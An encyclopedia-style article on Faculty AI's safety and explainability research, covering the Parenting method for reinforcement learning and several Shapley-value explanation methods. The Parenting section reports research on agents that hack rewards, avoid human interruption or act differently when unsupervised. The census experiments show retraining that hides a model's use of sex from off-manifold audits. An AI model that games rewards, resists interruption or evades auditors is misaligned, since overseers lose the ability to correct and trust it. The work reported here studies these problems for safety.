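# Faculty AI's safety and explainability research, including asymmetric Shapley values

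## Faculty's safety research and the Shapley value

Faculty is a London company that builds artificial-intelligence systems for businesses and public bodies. Between about 2019 and 2021, a small research team there published papers on how to explain and check machine-learning models, which the company presented as AI safety research. Most of the papers deal with explainability, the attempt to say why a model produced a particular output. They rework the Shapley value, a tool from game theory that divides a model's prediction among its features (inputs such as a person's age or the brightness of a pixel).

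Ilya Feige ran the company's research. The programme entry for a talk Feige gave in 2019, O'Reilly's *Concepts and tools for fairness, explainability, and robustness in machine learning*, gives the job title as director of AI and mentions a Harvard doctorate in theoretical physics and an earlier job at McKinsey. Christopher Frye, a research scientist, was first author of three of the team's papers. The main publications are:

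- Frye and Feige (2019), in *Parenting*, proposed a way to train an agent safely from a person's instructions and judgements.
- Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, brought knowledge of cause and effect into Shapley explanations. Colin Rowat works at the University of Birmingham.
- Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*, dealt with the unrealistic inputs on which most Shapley calculations rely.
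- Two further papers from 2020 applied Shapley values to gaps between groups in a model's decisions, and to images described by recognisable concepts instead of pixels.

Tom Heskes and colleagues at Radboud University and the company Machine2Learn, not Faculty, proposed causal Shapley values, which surveys often discuss alongside Faculty's methods.

### From superintelligence to everyday models

Faculty set out its motives in *Safety from the start*, an unsigned and undated essay on its website. The narrator recalls being a physics doctoral student and reading the blog *Overcoming Bias*, where Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that powerful AI threatened humanity more than global warming or pandemics did. That background fits Marc Warner, Faculty's co-founder and chief executive, so he may have written it. The essay probably dates from around 2020, since the narrator looks back on the blog from "over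 a decade later" and describes training as fixing a model to a single task, which would have been odd once general-purpose language models were common.

The essay's narrator grants that superintelligent AI may be decades off, but compares it to an asteroid due to hit in forty years, for which nobody would wait until year 39 to start preparing. Society would also need time to debate the ethical questions, which the narrator does not want to leave to technologists. Faculty therefore set up a safety research group early, but had it work on short- and medium-term problems first. The narrator reasons that an applied company is good at concrete problems, and that in the history of science such problems have often advanced a field more than philosophy has. The company expected some commercial return after about five years, but it came sooner because near-term safety turned out to be "profoundly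 helpful in doing regular AI".

By then Faculty divided the field into four areas: fairness ("doing the right thing"), robustness (continuing to do it in a complicated world), privacy, and explainability. Feige's 2019 talk covered all of these except privacy, and introduced them as safety concerns that already applied to models in use. When Faculty advertised a webinar to a commercial audience in *More accurate explainability with Asymmetric Shapley Values (NeurIPS)*, it led with fixing failures, improving performance and satisfying regulators, and never used the word "safety".

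Frye and colleagues made the same point more generally at the start of the asymmetric Shapley paper. They wrote that making AI more capable and making it safe are not generally aligned goals, but that they are aligned in explainability, since a developer who can see why a model fails can also improve it. This is plausible for the models they studied, but it also weakens the case for calling the work a safety programme, because companies have their own reasons to pay for research that improves their products. But the paper also warns that people may come to trust a model blindly because it comes with an explanation, so regulators should not approve a consequential algorithm just because it has one.

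In a footnote, the essay's narrator asks whether any of this helps with superintelligence. People understand asteroids, but nobody knows what technology a superintelligence would use, and someone who had tried to make cars safe before they were invented might have spent the time on "high friction horseshoes". The narrator replies that nobody can identify the right technology until it exists, when it is too late, and that there are "very good reasons" to think explainability and robustness tools will carry over to far more complex systems. The narrator does not give those reasons, although the link between the long-term worry and the published papers depends entirely on them.

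Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype who has long funded work on existential risk from AI, paid for the project behind the data-manifold paper, as Frye and colleagues acknowledge there. He also funded *Parenting*. The asymmetric Shapley paper contains no acknowledgement of funding from him.

The consulting group Accenture announced on 16 March 2026 that it had completed its purchase of Faculty and that Warner had become its chief technology officer (Accenture, 2026). Faculty's safety staff now test other companies' most advanced models, including OpenAI's o1, according to Faculty's *Lesson 10 OpenAI*. *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) lists Faculty's computational-biology tasks among the tests for Anthropic's ASL-4 level, which concerns help with state-scale biological research.

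### Parenting

*Parenting* is the paper closest to what researchers now call alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to do what people intend. It concerns reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent tries actions in an environment and learns from a numerical reward. Frye and Feige began with five ways this can go wrong. The agent may do something dangerous while experimenting (unsafe exploration) or collect reward in a way the designer never intended (reward hacking). It may also cause damage on the way to its goal, learn to avoid human interruption, or behave differently when no supervisor is present. Frye and Feige assumed that people already know which behaviour is dangerous, as parents do with small children, and called the agent's trainer its "parent".

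Their method has four components. One is human guidance, which comes before an action. At each step the agent checks how familiar its surroundings are, measured by $f$, the number of times it has already asked the parent for advice there. It then asks for advice with probability $p^f$, where the designer sets $p$. In new surroundings $f$ is 0, so the agent always asks. With $p = 0.5$, the probability falls to a half after one question and a quarter after two, while with $p = 0.99$ it is still about 98% after two. When the agent asks, it proposes two actions, and the parent can pick one, accept either, or reject both and get a new pair.

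The agent records short clips of its own behaviour, some starting with the action it currently rates highest and some with an alternative. The human acting as parent later says which of two clips they prefer, where both begin in the same state but differ in their first action.

Direct policy learning turns both sorts of answer into behaviour. The agent's policy $\pi(a|s)$ is the probability that it takes action $a$ in state $s$, and Frye and Feige train it as a prediction of the parent's choice. If two clips start in state $s_0$ with actions $a$ and $b$, the predicted probability that the parent prefers $a$ is

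$$\frac{\pi(a|s_0)}{\pi(a|s_0)+\pi(b|s_0)}$$

A policy that gives 0.3 to $a$ and 0.1 to $b$ predicts a preference for $a$ with probability 0.75, and training raises that probability if the parent chose $a$.

Other researchers, including Paul Christiano and colleagues, had used preferences to fit a reward function and then trained the agent to maximise it. Frye and Feige avoided this approach because comparisons between clips of equal length cannot determine the reward's zero point. Adding a constant to every step's reward raises both clips' totals by the same amount, but the constant matters when routes differ in length. In their example, with a reward of +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for irreversible damage, a careful route of seven steps earns 1 and a destructive route of five steps earns 0. Subtracting 1 from every step changes the totals to −6 and −5, so the agent now does better by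 causing the damage, although the parent's comparisons fit both reward functions equally well. A designer could tune the constant by trial, but would have to repeat this for each task, and the trials would themselves be risky.

An agent that only copies its parent's judgement of single moves will be short-sighted. Maturation, the component Frye and Feige present as new, addresses this by lengthening the clips. The agent first learns a policy $\pi_1$ from clips of one action. It then learns $\pi_2$ from clips of two actions, in which $\pi_2$ chooses the opening move and the finished $\pi_1$ chooses the last one, and so on. They explain the division of labour with chess. Suppose the parent can see only one move ahead. If $\pi_2$ chose both moves, it might end the clip on a brilliant position whose merit the parent cannot see, and the parent would mark it down. With $\pi_1$ in charge of the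 last move, the clip ends in something the parent can judge. If feedback is perfect and each policy finishes learning before the next begins, the procedure is equivalent to value iteration, a standard algorithm for finding optimal behaviour:

$$V_T(s)=\max_{a}\big\{r(s,a)+V_{T-1}(s')\big\}$$

Here $r(s,a)$ is the immediate reward for action $a$ in state $s$, $s'$ is the next state, and $V_T$ is the highest total reward available when the agent plans $T$ steps and then follows the parent's strategy. Each increase in clip length lets the agent plan one more step ahead.

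Frye and Feige tested the method in gridworlds, small environments that Jan Leike and colleagues designed in 2017 to isolate particular safety problems. In the unsafe exploration test, the agent had to reach a goal without falling into water. Frye and Feige trained it from scratch 1,000 times with each method and counted the deaths before it found the best route. The table gives means and standard deviations.

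| Method | Deaths in training | Guidance queries | Preference queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional reinforcement learning | 2300 ± 700 | none | none |
| Direct policy learning, no guidance | 47 ± 14 | none | 51 ± 13 |
| Parenting, lax ($p = 0.5$) | 15 ± 7 | 25 ± 5 | 6 ± 5 |
| Parenting, conservative ($p = 0.99$) | 0.6 ± 0.8 | 49 ± 8 | 0 |

The conservative agent asked roughly as many questions as the agent without guidance, but it asked them before it moved, and it died far less often.

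The other gridworlds gave similar results. After 50 queries, agents never pressed a button that would have disabled human interruption in any of 100 trials. In another 100 trials, none took a forbidden shortcut once the supervisor had gone, though in four the supervisor's absence changed the scene enough that the agent ran into a wall. Maturation was tested in a garden where the agent waters dry plants and can cheat by stepping into a bucket that makes every plant look watered. The parent's own strategy resulted in about two waterings per ten-step episode. A conventional agent, trained with the bucket removed, achieved more than five, and the parented agent came close to that after four rounds of progressively longer clips. In a fourth environment, where a careless push can trap a box in a corner, agents that had already learnt in 20 or 40 other layouts needed fewer queries in new ones.

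No people took part in these experiments. The parent was a program that knew the true reward and calculated exactly which clip was better, so its feedback was perfect. Frye and Feige say that future tests should relax this assumption. It severely limits the reward hacking result, because the agent stays out of the bucket only because the parent, which was given the correct reward, never approves of it. The experiments show that an agent can learn good judgement quickly and with few accidents, but not whether people would supply such judgement or keep it up through the 4,000 queries of the garden test. Frye and Feige acknowledge this dependence, writing that the method solves these problems because humans can solve them. That may not hold for superintelligence, the worry with which the company's essay begins.

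In 2026, learning from the preferences of people or other AI systems is a routine stage in building language models, as Faculty notes in its account of its work with OpenAI.

### The Shapley value

The team's other papers move from agents to explaining models that have already been trained. They start from the problem of dividing a sum that several players earned together according to what each contributed. Lloyd Shapley published a solution in 1953. In his method, the players join one at a time, and each player's share is the amount the total rises when they join, averaged over every possible order of joining.

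In explainability the players are features and the sum is the model's output. A coalition $S$ is a subset of features whose values are known while the rest are unknown, and a value function $v(S)$ gives the model's expected output in that situation. For $n$ features, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_v(i)=\sum_{\pi\in\Pi}\frac{1}{n!}\Big[v(\{j:\pi(j)\le\pi(i)\})-v(\{j:\pi(j)<\pi(i)\})\Big]$$

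The symbol $\pi$, which stood for a policy in *Parenting*, here stands for an order of the features. The set of all $n!$ orders is $\Pi$, and $\pi(j)$ is the position of feature $j$. The bracket is the change in expected output when feature $i$ is revealed. Many orders share the same bracket because it depends only on which features come earlier, not on their sequence. Ten features have 3,628,800 orders but only 1,024 coalitions. The number of coalitions still doubles with every added feature, so practitioners usually estimate the average from a random sample.

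Shapley's solution is the only one that satisfies four axioms, which Frye and colleagues state as follows in the asymmetric Shapley paper:

- Efficiency: $\sum_i \phi_v(i)=v(N)-v(\{\})$, where $N$ is the full set of features. The values add up to the difference between this prediction and the model's average prediction, with nothing left over.
- Linearity: if a value function $w$ is a weighted sum of two others, $w=2u+3v$ for example, then $\phi_w(i)=2\phi_u(i)+3\phi_v(i)$ for every feature $i$. If a model is a weighted sum of smaller models, its Shapley values are the same weighted sum of theirs.
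- Nullity: if adding feature $i$ never changes $v$, whatever the coalition, then $\phi_v(i)=0$.
- Symmetry: if features $i$ and $j$ always add the same amount to any coalition that contains neither, they receive equal values.

Much of the method's appeal to practitioners comes from this uniqueness, and it is narrower than it sounds. The axioms settle how to divide the output for a given $v$. They are silent on how to choose $v$, and a model offers no obvious choice, since it cannot run with half its inputs missing. The usual solution, the off-manifold or marginal value function, fills the gaps at random from the data:

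$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}_{p(x')}\left[f(x_S\sqcup x'_{\bar S})\right]$$

Here $x_S$ holds the known values for the case in question, $x'_{\bar S}$ holds the remaining values from a randomly drawn data point $x'$, and $\sqcup$ joins the two into one complete input. The draw ignores how the unknown features depend on the known ones. Anyone who finds a Shapley explanation misleading can object to the value function or to one of the axioms. Faculty's data-manifold paper replaces the value function, and its asymmetric Shapley paper drops the symmetry axiom.

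All of this yields local Shapley values, which explain one prediction. Global Shapley values average local ones over the data:

$$\Phi(i)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\phi^{(m)}(i)$$

Here $M$ is the number of data points, and $\phi^{(m)}(i)$ is feature $i$'s local value when the output to explain is the probability that the model gives to the true class of data point $m$. By the efficiency axiom, the global values add up to the model's accuracy minus a baseline, so each feature's value can be read as its share of the accuracy. Accuracy here means the expected accuracy of drawing each label at random from the model's predicted probabilities, so a case where the model gives the right class a probability of 0.8 counts as 0.8 rather than 1. The baseline is the accuracy of using the prediction for some other, randomly chosen data point. If 76% of cases fall in one of two classes and the model's average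 predictions match that split, the baseline is $0.76^2+0.24^2$, or about 0.64. The features share only the accuracy above this baseline, so global values can look small even for an accurate model.

### A worked example

In a simplified version of an example from Heskes and colleagues, a model predicts daily bicycle rentals from two features, season ($x_1$) and temperature ($x_2$), both on scales where the average is 0. The model's prediction, relative to average rentals, is $f = 2x_2$, which uses temperature but not season. The two features are still related, because the expected temperature in a season with value $x_1$ is $0.5x_1$. On a day when the season is 1 and the temperature is 2, the model predicts rentals of 4 above the average.

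The off-manifold value function has four values, one for each subset of the two features. When neither feature is known, the expected output is twice the average temperature, which is 0, so $v(\{\})=0$. When only the season is known, temperatures are still drawn from the whole data set, so $v(\{1\})=0$. When the temperature is known, the output is $2\times 2$ whether or not the season is known, so $v(\{2\})=v(\{1,2\})=4$. The two features can be added in two possible orders.

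| Order | Season adds | Temperature adds |
|---|---|---|
| Season, then temperature | 0 − 0 = 0 | 4 − 0 = 4 |
| Temperature, then season | 4 − 4 = 0 | 4 − 0 = 4 |
| Average (the Shapley value) | 0 | 4 |

The two values sum to 4, as efficiency requires, and season receives 0, as nullity requires, because knowing it never changes $v$. This is the right answer for someone who wants to know which inputs the formula uses. It may seem strange to someone planning bicycle stocks, because a season of 1 suggests a temperature of 0.5 and therefore more rentals than average. The off-manifold calculation ignores that link. On-manifold, asymmetric and causal Shapley values all use it, and they divide the same 4 differently.

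## Explanations with realistic inputs, group disparities and image concepts

In the bicycle example, season received no credit because the off-manifold calculation drew temperatures at random regardless of season. Faculty's data-manifold paper changes how the calculation fills in unknown features, and the team's two other 2020 papers change what the calculation explains.

### Splices and the data manifold

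The off-manifold calculation joins parts of two data points, which Frye and colleagues call splicing, and the resulting data point can be impossible. Faculty's *Why you should care about on-manifold explanations* (2020), a post on the company's website, gives an example using drivers' ages and years of experience. Most people learn to drive at about the same age, so the data points lie close to a line. A calculation that fixes age at 20 and draws experience at random can produce a 20-year-old who has been driving for 21 years.

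The region where realistic data lie, here the line, is the data manifold. A model has had no training away from it, so its output there may be close to arbitrary, but that output still enters the average. The on-manifold value function avoids this by averaging only over data points that share the known values $x_S$:

$$v^{\text{on}}(S)=\mathbb{E}_{p(x'|x_S)}\left[f(x')\right]$$

In the bicycle example, a season of 1 implies an expected temperature of 0.5. The model doubles the temperature, so knowing the season alone now raises the expected output to 1.

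| Known features | Off-manifold $v$ | On-manifold $v$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Season | 0 | 1 |
| Temperature | 4 | 4 |
| Both | 4 | 4 |

If season comes first, it adds 1 and temperature adds 3. If temperature comes first, it adds 4 and season adds nothing. The averages are 0.5 for season and 3.5 for temperature, which still sum to 4.

Frye and colleagues point out that two models with the same outputs on realistic data receive the same on-manifold explanation, however much their formulas differ. If every driver in a data set started driving at 17, an insurer could replace age in its formula with experience plus 17 without changing any driver's premium. All the off-manifold credit for age would move to experience, but the on-manifold credit would not change.

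On-manifold values also describe the data. As a model's predictions approach the true probabilities, $v^{\text{on}}(S)$ approaches $p(y|x_S)$, the probability of the outcome given the known features, so a feature gets credit for being informative about the outcome. Frye and colleagues checked this on a drug survey, using a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) to predict LSD use from ten yes-or-no answers about other drugs. They then trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of answers and measured how much accuracy each answer added on average. The results agreed with the on-manifold values of the original forest.

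### Two ways to learn the on-manifold function

With ten yes-or-no features, a program can look up the people who match the known answers. There may be no exact match when the inputs are continuous measurements or hundreds of pixels, so the on-manifold function has to come from a trained model, and the team built two kinds.

The first is a variational autoencoder, in which one neural network (the encoder) compresses a data point $x$ into a short code $z$ and another (the decoder) rebuilds the data point from the code. Frye and colleagues added a masked encoder, which receives only the known features, with −1 in place of each unknown one. Training maximises

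$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\left[\log p(x|z)\right]-D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,r(z|x_S)\big)-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

Here $q$ is the encoder, $p(x|z)$ the decoder and $r$ the masked encoder, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The first term rewards accurate rebuilding. The second trains the masked encoder to produce the codes that the full encoder would produce from the whole data point. The third, weighted by $\beta$, keeps the codes close to a simple distribution $p(z)$. To fill in missing features, the program draws a code from the masked encoder and decodes it into a complete, plausible data point. It then runs the model on many such points and averages the outputs.

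The second method avoids filling in missing features by training a surrogate model $g(x_S)$ on the known features alone to predict the original model's output $f(x)$, which is computed from all the features. Training minimises the squared error, which is lowest when $g(x_S)$ equals the on-manifold value function, the average of $f(x)$ over all cases that share the known features.

The table gives the mean squared error of each method on test data. MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits, and abalone are shellfish whose age the model predicts from their measurements.

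| Data | Off-manifold splicing | Autoencoder | Surrogate | Exact matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug survey | 0.0634 | 0.0536 | 0.0441 | 0.0436 |
| Abalone | 0.0647 | 0.0293 | 0.0200 | – |
| Census | 0.0344 | 0.0300 | 0.0250 | – |
| MNIST | 0.0448 | 0.0257 | 0.0121 | – |

No method can reach zero error, because part of an input does not determine the output. On the drug survey, where exact matching gives the lowest possible error, the surrogate's error was within 0.0005 of that minimum. The surrogate also needed about a tenth as many model evaluations as the autoencoder for the same precision. However, every new model needs its own surrogate, while one autoencoder works for all models trained on the same data. The splicing column shows how far off-manifold values are from on-manifold ones. It can't show that off-manifold values make worse explanations, because the on-manifold function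 minimises this error by definition.

### Outliers and a hidden use of sex

To show that splicing misleads, Frye and colleagues generated 10,000 artificial data points with 20 features each. Each point had a hidden value of 0 or 1. In 99% of points, every feature was a noisy reading of that value. In the remaining 1%, the outliers, the first five features reflected the opposite value. A standard outlier detector classified every point correctly. Since only the first five features break the pattern, the team counted an explanation of an outlier as wrong unless those five had the five largest Shapley values. Off-manifold explanations were wrong in a quarter of cases at the lowest noise level and two-thirds at the highest. On-manifold explanations were wrong far less often at every noise level.

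This happens because a splice often joins features from a point with the switch at 0 to features from a point with the switch at 1, which creates outliers. However, the team knew the exact distribution of this data, so the on-manifold values did not contain the errors that a learned approximation would introduce in practice.

Their census experiment is closer to a real audit. They trained a neural network on records of about 49,000 people from the 1994 US census to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They then trained it further, penalizing any change in its output when they switched a person's recorded sex. The new network made the same prediction as the old one for 98.5% of the data and was equally accurate. Its off-manifold Shapley value for sex was zero. An auditor relying on that figure would have cleared a model that treated men and women almost as before. The on-manifold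 values were similar for both networks.

Splicing can also distort global values, which should divide the model's accuracy among its features. Seven of the abalone model's eight features are closely related lengths and weights. One feature received a large negative off-manifold value, as if the model would do better without it, while all the on-manifold values were positive.

### Dividing up a gap between groups

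In the census experiment, the Shapley values divide up the model's accuracy, which is an indirect way to look for unfairness. Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for Fair Machine Learning*, divided up the unfairness itself. They start from a sensitive attribute $a$, a characteristic such as sex or race on which a decision should not unfairly depend. Their main measure is the demographic parity difference, the gap between two groups' average rates of favourable predictions. With the groups labelled 0 and 1, they replace the model's output $f(x)$ by

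$$g_a(x)=f(x)\,\frac{(-1)^a}{p(a)}\qquad v(S)=\mathbb{E}_{p(x')}\left[g_a(x_S\sqcup x'_{\bar S})\right]$$

where $p(a)$ is the share of people in group $a$. Predictions for group 0 count positively and those for group 1 negatively, with more weight per person in the smaller group. The sign and weight follow the person's true group even when a splice changes the recorded one.

By the efficiency axiom, one person's values sum to $g_a(x)$ minus its average over the data with $a$ held fixed. Now average over everyone. A share $p(a)$ of people belong to group $a$, which cancels the $1/p(a)$, so the first term becomes group 0's mean prediction minus group 1's. The second term contains the overall mean prediction once with a plus and once with a minus, and vanishes. That leaves

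$$\sum_i\Phi_g(i)=\mathbb{E}[f(x)\,|\,a=0]-\mathbb{E}[f(x)\,|\,a=1]$$

which is the demographic parity difference, taken over predicted probabilities. Each feature's global value is its share of the gap.

With different weights, the same construction works for other definitions of fairness. One is equalised odds, which compares the groups only among people with the same true outcome. Another allows for resolving variables, which are features through which a sensitive attribute may legitimately influence a decision. The team's asymmetric Shapley paper treats resolving variables differently, in a test on college admissions.

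Begley and colleagues repeated the suppression of sex on a version of the same census data. The demographic parity difference fell only slightly, from 0.193 to 0.184. The fairness value of sex fell to zero, while those of marital status and relationship rose. Relationship is an obvious proxy for sex, since its categories include husband and wife.

They conclude that fairness values resist manipulation because nobody can shrink their sum without making the model fairer. That is true of the sum, but an auditor can get the sum without Shapley values, by subtracting one group's average prediction from the other's. The method's contribution is to divide that sum among features, and the retraining easily changed the division. They use the off-manifold value function because it is more common, though they call the conditional one more natural in a footnote. Judging by the data-manifold experiment,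 an on-manifold version would probably have left sex with much of its share.

### Correcting a model instead of replacing it

The linearity axiom suggested a way to repair an unfair model as well. Begley and colleagues keep the original model $f$ fixed and train a correction $\delta$, so that the new model is $f+\delta$. The Shapley values of the original and the correction then add up, feature by feature, to those of the corrected model, and a developer can see what the repair changed. To keep the result a valid probability, they make the adjustment on the log-odds scale:

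$$\delta(x)=\sigma\left(\sigma^{-1}(f(x))+\tilde\delta(x)\right)-f(x)$$

The function $\sigma$ turns log-odds into probabilities, and $\tilde\delta$ is a small neural network that existing fairness algorithms can train. The team tried one by Agarwal and colleagues, which turns the fairness requirement into a series of reweighted prediction problems, and one by Zhang and colleagues, in which a second network is trained to predict the sensitive attribute from the model's output. Besides the census data, the team used COMPAS, a set of US criminal records for predicting reoffending, with race as the sensitive attribute. The table compares the accuracy (%) of models trained from scratch with that of corrected models, at two limits on the demographic parity difference.

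| Data and algorithm | From scratch, limit 0.1 | Corrected, limit 0.1 | From scratch, limit 0.01 | Corrected, limit 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census, Agarwal | 84.71 | 84.69 | 83.29 | 83.23 |
| Census, Zhang | 84.65 | 84.74 | 83.15 | 82.99 |
| COMPAS, Agarwal | 74.05 | 74.24 | 73.11 | 72.73 |
| COMPAS, Zhang | 75.19 | 74.24 | 74.15 | 73.20 |

Begley and colleagues report no loss in performance. That fits the census data, but with Zhang's algorithm on COMPAS the corrected models did about one percentage point worse. The COMPAS test set has only about 1,050 people, so the difference is about ten people and may be chance. The figures also somewhat overstate every method's performance, since each is the best test result among all the runs that met the limit.

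The correction's clearer advantage is stability. Zhang's algorithm trains two networks against each other, and training can fail. With the equalised odds gap limited to 0.01, the census model trained from scratch ended up giving everyone the same prediction, with 75.43% accuracy, while the corrected model reached 83.53%. A correction also works for a model that the developer can only query remotely.

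The explanations of the corrected census model show how it closed the gap between groups. Marital status still favoured one group, and the model used sex and relationship to offset that advantage. A regulator might object to this, even though the groups' averages match.

### From pixels to concepts

Images pose another difficulty, because a single pixel means little to anyone. A heat map may show that a model's decision depended on a face without telling whether age or sex mattered. de Mijolla, Frye and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Interpretable Model Explainability on High-Dimensional Data*, calculate Shapley values for a smaller set of meaningful quantities instead. They need a function $z(x)$ that turns an image into those quantities, called latent features, and a function $\tilde x(z)$ that turns them back into an image. The value function is

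$$\tilde v(S)=\mathbb{E}_{p(x')}\left[f(\tilde x(z^{\text{mix}}))\right],\qquad z^{\text{mix}}=z_S(x)\sqcup z_{\bar S}(x')$$

The program takes some latent features from one image and the rest from another to form $z^{\text{mix}}$, converts $z^{\text{mix}}$ into an image and runs the model on it. The latent features can be frequencies, factors such as position and size that an autoencoder has learned to separate, or labelled attributes that an image-editing network can change.

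The method was first tested on a model with a known answer, a rule that counted white pixels in the top half of pictures of simple shapes. It correctly gave nearly all the credit to the shape's vertical position and size. On photographs of celebrities, a network trained to predict the label "attractive" relied most on gender. Women in the data are more than twice as likely as men to have that label.

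The robustness finding concerns adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a classifier fail. de Mijolla and colleagues compared two classifiers for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, one trained in the ordinary way and one trained to resist such changes. They described each image by its spatial frequencies, where low frequencies carry large shapes and high ones carry fine detail. The robust classifier relied mainly on low frequencies, while the ordinary one was also sensitive to high frequencies. One adversarial change switched the ordinary classifier's answer from "horse" to "ship", and the explanation attributed the mistake to high-frequency features. A pair of classifiers for larger ImageNet photographs showed the same pattern. This is a correlation in two pairs of models, so it does not show that ignoring fine detail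 is enough to make a classifier robust.

The paper acknowledges that the chosen representation limits the quality of the explanations. Its example is a model that detects whether a handwritten digit contains a hole. The autoencoder had not fully separated stroke thickness from hole size, so the explanation could attribute some of one feature's effect to the other. The method also has a weakness that the paper does not discuss. It samples the unknown latent features independently of the known ones, so when latent features depend on each other, it again produces combinations that lie off the data manifold.

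### Credit for features a model never uses

The main objection to on-manifold values is that they can give credit to features the model doesn't use. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum raised it before Faculty's paper, in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019). Their example has two features that are always equal, with 0 and 1 equally likely, and a model that outputs the first. When both features are 1, the output is 0.5 above average. If the second feature is revealed first, the expected output rises from 0.5 to 1, so the on-manifold calculation gives each feature 0.25. The off-manifold calculation gives the second feature nothing. Season's 0.5 in the bicycle example arises in the same way as the second feature's 0.25.

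This does not break the nullity axiom, because the axiom concerns the value function, and knowing the second feature does change $v^{\text{on}}$. Janzing and colleagues reply that people care about the model, not about $v$. They treat a program's inputs as causes of its output, so they find the effect of one input by setting it and leaving the others as they would otherwise be, as the off-manifold function does. Many authors therefore call that function "interventional", though causal Shapley values, from Heskes and colleagues, intervene on the features in the world rather than on the program's inputs.

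Their simulations define the true answer as each feature's coefficient in a linear model times the feature's distance from its average. Off-manifold values equal exactly this for linear models, so the simulations favour them. Faculty's outlier test has the opposite bias because its true answer is a broken correlation in the data, so neither test can show which standard is right.

In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) call the choice a catch-22. Off-manifold values depend on how a model behaves on inputs that will never occur, and a dishonest developer can exploit that. On-manifold values depend on which features the analyst chooses to list. If a second temperature column, in Fahrenheit, is added to the bicycle example, season comes first in only a third of the orders. Its value falls from 0.5 to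 0.33 and the two temperatures get 1.83 each, even though the predictions haven't changed.

Frye and colleagues answer the objection about unused features by arguing that use should be judged by the model's behaviour on real data, not by which features appear in its formula. A formula can be rewritten so that a feature disappears while every real person gets the same result, as the census experiment nearly showed. They add that off-manifold values are not even a controlled test of the formula, since a neural network may do anything on inputs unlike its training data. This reply is strong for an auditor looking for discrimination but weaker for an engineer who expects the data to change. Two models that agree today may give different results once the old correlations break, depending on which inputs their formulas contain.

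On-manifold credit for sex is ambiguous. It shows that sex is informative about the model's output, which can be true even when the model uses only features that most people would consider legitimate.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the choice between on-manifold and off-manifold Shapley values depends on the purpose. In the first example, loan applicants lowered their predicted risk of default by setting features to the average, starting with those that had the highest Shapley values. Risk fell much faster with off-manifold values, because on-manifold values can give credit to features that the model does not use, and changing those does not lower the risk. In the second example, 40 of 1,000 genes determined a simulated response to a drug. On-manifold values found more of the 40 when the model was of a kind that picks a few features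 from each correlated group. But off-manifold values did about as well with a model that spreads its weight over correlated genes, and this took seconds instead of six hours. Chen and colleagues consider off-manifold values the better choice for most applications of explainable AI, where the aim is to explain the model itself.

The later paper *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) proposes a compromise that keeps the interventional approach but restricts it to the data manifold. The resulting values are robust to manipulation of the model off the manifold but lose some causal accuracy.

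The dispute continued in 2025 and 2026, though more authors now accept that the two functions answer different questions. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) finds off-manifold values useful for models that use few features, and on-manifold values useful when inputs are closely correlated. According to *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), the on-manifold form has become standard. But recent releases of TreeSHAP, a widely used program for tree-based models, default to the off-manifold form, as Gnasso notes in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026). Gnasso says the choice is "not a settled matter", but prefers on-manifold values for identifying which features carry information about a prediction, and provides confidence intervals for them.

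Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, recommend that every study state which value function it used. The advice is needed, since *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) lists Frye and colleagues among the supporters of the interventional approach, which they argued against.

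## Asymmetric Shapley values

In the bicycle example, season's on-manifold value was 0.5, the average of 1 when season comes first and 0 when it comes second. Someone who knows that season affects temperature, but not the reverse, may see no reason to count the order that puts temperature first. Frye, Rowat and Feige presented a method based on this idea at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2020. Their asymmetric Shapley values (ASVs) let the user decide how much each order counts.

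### The argument against symmetry

Ordinary Shapley values weight all orders equally because of the symmetry axiom. Frye and colleagues asked when this axiom has any effect on an explanation. It applies when features $i$ and $j$ add the same amount to every coalition $S$ that contains neither. The on-manifold value function then implies

$$p(\hat y\,|\,x_S,x_i)=p(\hat y\,|\,x_S,x_j)$$

where $\hat y$ is the class that the model predicts. The two features then carry identical information about the model's output, whatever else is known. Both may be irrelevant, but the nullity axiom already covers that case. Otherwise the usual reason is that each feature fixes the other, as the setting of a dimmer switch fixes the brightness of a lamp. A user who knows that the switch controls the lamp might want to give it all the credit, but symmetry requires an even split.

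One NeurIPS reviewer found this argument rather circular and weak. The argument covers only interchangeable features, but dropping the axiom can change the values of any features that share information. For example, season adds 1 when it comes first and temperature adds 4, so they are not interchangeable, yet ASVs can still divide the credit between them differently.

### Weighting the orders

The ASV formula replaces the equal weight $1/n!$ with a weight $w(\pi)$ for each order $\pi$:

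$$\phi_v^{(w)}(i)=\sum_{\pi\in\Pi}w(\pi)\Big[v(\{j:\pi(j)\le\pi(i)\})-v(\{j:\pi(j)<\pi(i)\})\Big]$$

The weights cannot be negative and must sum to 1. With two features there are two orders, so one weight determines the explanation. In the bicycle example, if the season-first order has weight $w$, season receives $w$ and temperature receives $4-w$.

| Weights | Season | Temperature |
|---|---|---|
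| Season first only | 1 | 3 |
| Both orders equally | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Temperature first only | 0 | 4 |

These differences depend on the on-manifold value function. Off the manifold, season added 0 and temperature 4 in both orders, so changing the weights would not change the result. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026), which applies ASVs to genetic data, also finds that symmetric and asymmetric values are the same off the manifold in its small worked examples. Order can still matter off the manifold if a model's features interact. Frye and colleagues use the on-manifold function for all their ASVs, arguing that nobody can build in causal knowledge "without first getting the correlations right".

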